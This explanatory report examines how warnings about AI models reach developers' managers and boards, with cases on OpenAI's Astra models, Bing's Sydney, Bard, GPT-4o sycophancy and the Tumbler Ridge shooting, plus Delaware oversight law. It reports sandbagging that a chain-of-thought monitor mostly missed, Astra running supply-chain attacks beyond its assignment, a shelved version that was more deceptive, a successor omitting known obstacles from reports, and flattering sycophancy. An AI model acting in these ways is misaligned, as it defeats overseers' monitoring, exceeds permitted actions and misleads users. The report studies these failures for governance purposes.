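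OpenAI also tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately perform poorly, without being detected. It instructed the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether it is inclined to sandbag on its own. OpenAI still concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

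### Three versions of Astra

The dates of three successive versions of Astra show feedback arriving at different points relative to the release.

| Model | Public release | Test | When the result became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Rollout from 3 September 2026 | AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks | In part on 3 September; AISI's own account on 28 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | OpenAI's internal tests | 28 September, with the news of the shelving |
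| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | AISI's hardened network | 1 December |

AISI published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's rollout. It had tested a pre-release version in simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

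OpenAI had findings from this evaluation by 3 September, when it published them in the system card. The card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why 12% became 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out. The publication date does not show whether OpenAI's executives received the findings before they decided to launch.

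Readers of the full card could therefore find the problem on release day, but OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) leaves it out. The overview presents Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's own tests support that. In one, Sol attacked a planted decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The card gives no rate for Sol on AISI's supply-chain test, so readers could not tell from it that Astra had done worse than its predecessor there. That comparison became available on 28 September. This is a mild case of filtered feedback because OpenAI did publish the damaging result, but a director who read only the summary would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

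AISI's result has weaknesses too. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and Sol may have completed fewer attacks partly because it is less capable. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If the model attacked only because it correctly identified the simulation, the test overstates the danger. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

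AISI's agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, so AISI can warn the company but cannot hold back a release. The UK government says it wants to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", and testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release gave it that chance. The Prime Minister received AISI's findings before the public did, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. By then, the model had been on the market for about two weeks.

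Those findings concerned Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had expected the test to last for months, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. Overseers need to know about those safeguards, but also what the model can do if someone gets past them, which is what AISI measured.

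Safety test results for GPT-6.1 Astra arrived in time for OpenAI to shelve the model's planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not quite meet the bar on staying within scope or on how it told users about its work.

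As at Texas City, the company that measured the hazard also made the decision, but OpenAI acted on what it found and cancelled the launch. Outsiders know little more than that. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. The decision followed a summer of security incidents, so it is hard to say whether the same scores would have stopped a launch without them.

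OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it announced the shelving. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. One of Jain's complaints about GPT-6.1 was similar. An outsider would need the shelved model's scores to judge whether its successor had met the same standard or OpenAI had lowered the standard.

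### Why developers move quickly and test in stages

Competition is the obvious reason to release models quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing for business customers. Overseers should take developers' other reasons more seriously. Laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything that users do, and OpenAI based its monitoring for outside users on what it had learned from employees' use of Astra.

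OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but says it is confident in releasing Astra because the model is more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. If so, delaying the release keeps customers on a worse-behaved model. However, AISI's tests suggested that Astra is less likely to respect those restrictions. OpenAI's argument also rests on how often the models misbehave, not how much damage they could do, even though Astra is the first model it has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

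Releasing a model in stages is a reasonable compromise, because a problem does less harm among a few customers than among millions. It works only if each stage lasts long enough for results to arrive. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. AISI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol became public more than three weeks after the first stage began.

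## Warnings from testers and users

Testers and users can notice problems that no evaluation measures. A tester may find a chatbot's answers fawning, or a user may see it turn hostile after a long conversation. Their warnings usually go first to a product team, which weighs them against metrics it already relies on.

The most influential numbers often come from an A/B test. The company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares how often they and users of the old version approve of the answers or return to the product. The result is easy to rank and put in a briefing, and managers may have targets that depend on it. A tester who says a model feels wrong can rarely say how often it goes wrong or what harm will follow. Managers then ask the tester for more evidence but may not ask what the A/B test could have missed.

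Testers' warnings about how a product feels also come late, because nobody can judge this until the product is nearly finished. By then the company has usually chosen a launch date. A delay is hard to defend because its drawbacks are obvious and nobody can point to the harm it prevented.

### Bing and Bard

In February 2023, Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. On 23 November 2022, a test user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had insulted the user and claimed that nobody would listen to a complaint. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft said that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

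*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a complaint about the chatbot that reached a customer service agent who did not seem to know which product the forum users meant. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

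Others at Microsoft may have known more. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), the company spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive answers that dated back to November. In its own statement, Microsoft mentioned only "insights" from early testing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without more training.

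Within days of the launch, users and journalists met the same hostility. Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. In the first week, 77% of users had approved of the chatbot, but a chatbot can please most people and still threaten a few. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had also tested Sydney on real users, and at least one of them had apparently encountered this behaviour.

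Google's staff warned the company directly about its chatbot Bard. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees who tested Bard wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its scuba diving advice could kill. In February 2023 one employee asked colleagues in an internal message group not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people saw the note. In March members of the team that reviewed AI risks concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

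Bloomberg's sources say that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Even if she is right, her statement doesn't make clear whether those leaders also saw her team's conclusion. If they saw only the list, they could have weighed the risks themselves and approved the launch without having to reject a recommendation of "not ready".

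Google opened Bard to the public that month. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and one former employee said trying to work on fairness had affected their performance review. If these accounts are accurate, Google was making later warnings less likely to reach anyone.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

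OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of overruling its testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that it made on each update to GPT-4o, a model it had first released in 2024 after testing that some staff considered rushed:

- Offline evaluations scored the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
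- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of deception and false statements more to track progress.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, a step known as a "vibe check".
- A small A/B test measured real users' approval, preferences and usage.

The April version did well on the offline and A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team.

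The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH "off" because it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The disagreement matters because managers are easier to excuse for discounting vague unease than for discounting a fault that the company had already told its models to avoid.

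OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good scores against a subjective impression, and they went with the scores. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI accepted that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took roughly five days from release, and was that quick partly because anyone could spot the fault in a single reply.

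The A/B test probably missed the problem because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used in its training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it had added a rating based on such clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main rating, which had kept flattery in check. Because the model had already learned to win users' approval, the A/B test was a poor independent check.

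OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use meant a better product. In late 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, but it means a high return rate isn't clear evidence of a good product.

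After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates first, and describe known limitations when announcing even small updates.

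These rules address the mistake directly but do not name the person who gives approval. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over its behaviour, but it acted on internal test results, which are easier to defend than a tester's impression.

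Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back only as far as a March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less flattering model, did not replace it as the default until August.

### Complaints from the public

In March 2025, a month before HH launched, some delighted users wrote to OpenAI's leaders that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. A company that counts only complaints would miss such messages, because people can enjoy a product while it harms them.

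OpenAI did not then know how common conversations with distressed users were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress. Yet in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, had already found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders. Employees argued over whether Replika, an app that offers chatbot companions, should keep using the technology. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger and her colleagues appear to have influenced the rules for other companies' products, but OpenAI later built a companionable chatbot of its own.

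In the United States, users can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints concerning major AI companies, which the outlet obtained through a public records request. The complaints range from billing disputes to disturbing conversations, and some are about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with the AI company xAI. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* covers another set of complaints, in which people described ChatGPT's effects on mental illness.

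The FTC does not answer each complaint but uses them to direct its investigations. Its spokesperson would not say whether the complaints had led to any inquiry into an AI service. Nobody had verified the claims, and not all of them described harm from using AI. One person told the agency that GPT-4o had helped their recovery and that they had fallen ill when OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI later produced far more informative figures from its own data. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show each of three kinds of sign. The last column shows those shares as numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

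| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people are ill or unhappy for other reasons. Even if all 200 FTC complaints had come from the smallest group in a single week, that would be about one complaint for every 2,800 people in the group, so a regulator that relied on complaints would have had almost no idea of the scale.

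OpenAI says that newer safeguards cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it does not give the rate of these answers in ordinary use, before or after the change. If the chatbot still responded badly to one in a hundred of the users with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week. Without the actual rate, boards and regulators can tell that the product improved but not how much danger remains.

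Lawsuits may force companies to disclose more. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and finally gave him instructions for ending his life. The crisis-line suggestions imply that the software had detected some sign of danger. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for such signs, so probably no employee saw them.

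After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had blamed long conversations for Bing's strange behaviour. Microsoft was describing problems with tone and accuracy rather than safeguards, but its warning should have prompted other developers to test long conversations.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, before dying by suicide. Six victims died at the town's secondary school. OpenAI itself had received a warning more than seven months earlier.

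In June 2025 an automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which described scenes of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

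OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a statement quoted in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), the company said the case had not met that threshold. It argued that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had privacy concerns.

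Automated searches for users who are planning attacks can flag far more harmless people than planners, because planners are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 800 people, is planning an attack. A system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 720 planners and about 800,000 harmless users. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept all the true ones, the company would still refer about 8,000 harmless people to the police, or about 11 for every planner. OpenAI makes the same general point about its searches for users in distress, comparing them to screening for a rare disease.

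However, police could treat a referral as information to compare with what they already know, without sending officers to someone's door. They had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. If some of those visits came before June 2025, the flag would have meant more to police than to OpenAI, which had no way of knowing about them. Even so, nobody can say that a referral would have prevented the shooting, because police already had warnings of their own.

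The word "imminent" in the rule also excluded early warnings by design, because someone who is thinking about violence months ahead does not pose an imminent risk. Banning the account ended OpenAI's view of it but did not stop the shooter from using ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company discovered another account only after the police had named the shooter.

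OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, after the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, it promised better detection of banned users who return, stronger procedures for contacting police and a direct contact point for Canadian officers. In the passage Castanet quotes, the new procedures still apply when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk", so OpenAI may have kept some form of its old threshold. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* says the company also agreed to work more closely with health agencies.

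Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports Altman's apology to the victims for not alerting the police. It also covers an unrelated finding by Canadian privacy authorities that OpenAI had collected too much personal information while developing ChatGPT. A company that reads more conversations and refers more users to the police will raise the same privacy concern, so Canadian authorities will have to decide what it should look for and how long it may keep the results.

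Most of what is publicly known about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT came from journalists. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by reported chats about a classroom shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). The same reporting alleged that the chatbot had taught the shooter to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Another media report followed that November (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If these allegations are right, both ChatGPT's answers and the decision not to call the police were part of the failure.

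British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Victims' families say that OpenAI knew about the violent messages and chose not to act. In November OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The company argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. OpenAI may have good legal grounds in both disputes, but in the meantime outsiders cannot check what its staff knew in June 2025.

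### Hindsight and missing records

All these cases came to attention because something went wrong, and it is easy to find a warning once the outcome is known. In April 2025 OpenAI's managers had one unfavourable impression among many good results. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release. If 100 independent signals each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless update would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a company that stopped for every warning would release almost nothing.

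The software developer Simon Willison is more critical, writing that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). His criticism is persuasive for HH, because the testers were judging a quality that the other tests did not measure. Whether testers usually deserve that much weight depends on how often they are right, including about updates that caused no trouble. The following invented record of 40 launches shows what a company would need to count.

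| | Launch went badly | Launch went well |
|---|---|---|
| Testers warned | 4 | 6 |
| Testers did not warn | 3 | 27 |

Testers warned about four of the seven bad launches, but they also warned about six launches that went well, so their warnings were right only 40% of the time. A journalist who investigates only the bad launches would miss those six and may conclude that the company ignores good advice. The warnings were still useful, because launches without one went badly only 10% of the time. If a delay would reliably fix the problem, it makes sense to wait after a warning whenever a bad launch would do more than two and a half times as much harm as the delay. Without a warning, a bad launch would have to do more than ten times as much harm to justify waiting.

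Such a table is hard to fill in because when a warning stops a launch, nobody finds out whether the launch would have gone badly. A company can partly solve this by first releasing the disputed version to a small group, as long as it measures what the tester was worried about. It also has to decide what counts as going badly. Bard's testers described answers they had seen, and their descriptions may have been accurate even if nobody was ever hurt by following Bard's advice. Bloomberg's article, published a month after the launch, reports no injuries.

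A record of a tester's warning would be most useful if staff wrote it before the outcome was known. It would contain the tester's own words, the model version, the name of the person who received the warning and the reason for overriding it. The tester could add a prediction, such as "users will complain about flattery within a week", for someone else to check later. The company would have to follow up launches without warnings in the same way, or it would never count the problems its testers missed.

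For violent conversations, the equivalent record would show how many accounts OpenAI had banned, how many its staff considered referring to police and how many of those users later hurt someone. OpenAI has the first two numbers and the police would have to supply the third, so neither can judge the threshold for referral alone. Old warnings can also disappear. Willison (2023) linked to the November 2022 complaint about Sydney, and later added that Microsoft's forum was gone and only an archived copy remained.

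### Proposals for reports from outside

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised more ways for people to test models and give direct feedback before a launch. One of these is a volunteer testing phase. This could reveal faults sooner, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and their reports would still go only to the company.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's law on frontier developers, argues that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. Its reason is that a developer may be unable to see what happens once others run its model on their own computers. Wider reporting also matters when a model stays on company servers. In Bing's case, OpenAI supplied the technology, Microsoft ran the product, and the complaint was on a support forum.

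Matias and Zhang also recommend making reports easier to submit and setting common standards for describing an incident and analysing it afterwards. A standard form could ask for the product version, the date and the full conversation, so that somebody else can try to reproduce the fault. The customer service agent who didn't recognise Sydney would at least have known where to send the complaint. These proposals are brief and untested. The FTC's collection already mixes serious allegations with billing disputes and mistaken identities, so an agency that makes reporting easier will need more staff to sort the complaints.

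They also ask for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. A company may play down a fault, while a competitor or a person suing the company may exaggerate it. Outside researchers who test how a chatbot responds to violent plans will produce conversations like those that got the Tumbler Ridge account banned. A reporting scheme would need a way to register these researchers in advance, so that developers do not close their accounts before they can report what they found.

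## Safety reporting to boards and directors' duty of oversight

Bard's reviewers and ChatGPT's testers took their warnings to managers, who decided what to do with them. Directors can overrule managers, but only on problems they know about. Delaware company law therefore requires directors to arrange for such problems to be reported to them. The rule matters far outside Delaware because most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there.

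### Two tests for directors

Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. If they breach it and the company loses money, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf. In such a derivative suit, any damages go to the company, not to the people the company harmed.

The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 settlement. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little, because he thought their claim was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

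Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), an article by a law firm, gives the two situations in which directors may be liable:

- They utterly failed to set up any reporting or information system.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags", or signs of serious trouble.

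Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith. A company's charter can protect directors from paying for careless mistakes but not for acts in bad faith, so whether directors have to pay can depend on which of the two a judge finds.

In STAMP's terms, the first test covers a missing feedback channel and the second covers feedback that directors received and ignored. Late or filtered feedback fits neither test well, since directors can't have consciously ignored a report they never saw. In Stone, the bank AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The court still rejected the claim, because the board had a reasonable reporting system and nothing had alerted it to the failure.

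### What the cases found wrong with the channels

In the successful cases below, the judges decided only whether a suit could proceed. At that stage a judge takes the shareholders' allegations as true, so the rulings show which reporting channels are legally inadequate but don't establish what the directors actually did.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people. According to Beresford Booth, management was receiving reports of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no process for hearing about food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made a single product. Blue Bell argued that it followed government food rules, but the court did not accept this as board oversight.

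The drug developer Clovis's most promising product was an experimental lung cancer drug. The trial's rules allowed the company to count a patient's response only after a later scan confirmed it, but Clovis published response rates that included unconfirmed cases. Shareholders alleged that the board had seen reports revealing this and did nothing, and in 2019 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let the claim proceed. AI developers have similar choices about what to count, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's refusals on its biology test, so a director who sees only one figure needs to ask what was counted.

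The 2021 Boeing case involved both tests. Shareholders who sued over the two 737 MAX crashes alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that no rule required management to bring safety problems to the board, and that employees' complaints reached management but not the board. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, mainly as a public relations problem. The second crash came less than five months later. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors go ahead, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise.

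In the 2023 McDonald's case, the Court of Chancery held that officers, the executives who run a company, also have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court reasoned that officers must look for trouble in their own areas and report it upwards. By the same reasoning, an AI company's head of safety could be liable for knowingly keeping a red flag from the board.

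Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* describes a January 2026 ruling about eXp World Holdings, an estate agency group. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive hid credible reports of sexual assault and retained employees implicated in them. The court let claims proceed against him and certain other officers and directors, and warned that a superficial response to a red flag may be insufficient. This is the closest Delaware law comes to punishing filtered feedback, though the shareholders must still prove that the chief executive hid the reports knowingly.

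### Why most claims fail

Chancellor Allen described the oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Boeing's next case shows why. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737 MAX over Portland, Oregon. Workers had removed its bolts to repair a defect and had not replaced them or recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of alleged red flags, including reports to the board about inexperienced workers and weak quality control.

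In August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, dismissed the suit. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* reports that 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports and presentations to the board. Zurn concluded that the directors had built robust reporting and used their judgement about what to do with the information. A red flag supports a claim only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

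Boeing's board received far more safety information in 2024 than in 2018, but none of it could have mentioned the missing bolts, because nobody on the factory floor had written anything down. The court examined reporting to the board, although the gap was on the factory floor. The ruling may be fair to the directors, who could not have known about one door, but it is little evidence of whether the company could detect its own mistakes.

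Another limit is the difference between legal duties and ordinary business risk. Directors may accept a business risk they judge worthwhile, but they may not choose to break the law. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a major hack in 2020, and shareholders alleged that its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022, partly because they did not allege that the company had broken any cybersecurity law. Reporting to the board was poor, but that was not enough to show bad faith.

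Even a strong suit reaches a ruling or trial only years after the harm. The court ruled on the door plug 31 months after the accident. Facebook's shareholders sued over privacy breaches that became public in 2018, when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. Their case against the directors of Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not reach trial until July 2025. The parties settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg testified, so the public lost the chance to hear under oath what the directors had known. The defendants later agreed to pay Meta $190 million.

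### What shareholders can inspect

Shareholders need evidence to plead bad faith, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. A shareholder obtained Blue Bell's board minutes this way. The minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, so the court inferred that the board had not discussed it.

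In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The amended law lists the records a shareholder can normally obtain, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received in connection with the board's actions, and directors' independence questionnaires. Emails and text messages are not on the list. A court can order further records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce something equivalent.

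Supporters of the change wanted to spare companies expensive searches through years of messages. The drawback for AI safety is that people often give warnings informally. If a safety researcher emails a warning to an executive who leaves it out of the board's papers, a shareholder who gets only the formal record will see nothing wrong. The change also affects how companies keep minutes. Sparse minutes give a future plaintiff less to quote, but after Marchand they may suggest that nobody discussed the hazard.

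### How the duty might apply to AI

No court has yet shown how these rules apply to AI safety. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. *Operational AI Washing*, written for Law360 by lawyers at the firm Akerman, also found no final decision. One derivative suit, in a federal court in California, accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit concerns the use of creative works, images and voiceprints in training, not dangerous behaviour by a model.

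A future plaintiff would probably argue that model safety is as critical to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. It is harder to say whether releasing a risky model breaks a law or is only a bad business decision. California has made this easier to answer by requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Directors who knowingly let the company break its own framework could no longer defend that decision as a business judgement. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A statement that the company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to violate, so vague wording protects directors as well as the company.

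OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a stated public purpose. Shareholders who think the directors have ignored that purpose can sue, but for a listed company they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Users and bystanders have no such right. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to other people the company affects.

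### OpenAI's safety committee

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, and reversed the decision within days. The company has since assigned a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, to review safety before major releases. The committee became central to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company's nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before allowing the restructuring.

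Under Delaware's conditions, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same safety information. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for a board committee, and may give other companies a weaker version of this arrangement.

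The chair's access covers only what the corporation's board is given, so the chair also misses anything management leaves out of the board's papers. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, let the committee demand reports and reverse management's decisions, but the right to demand reports helps directors only if they know what to ask for.

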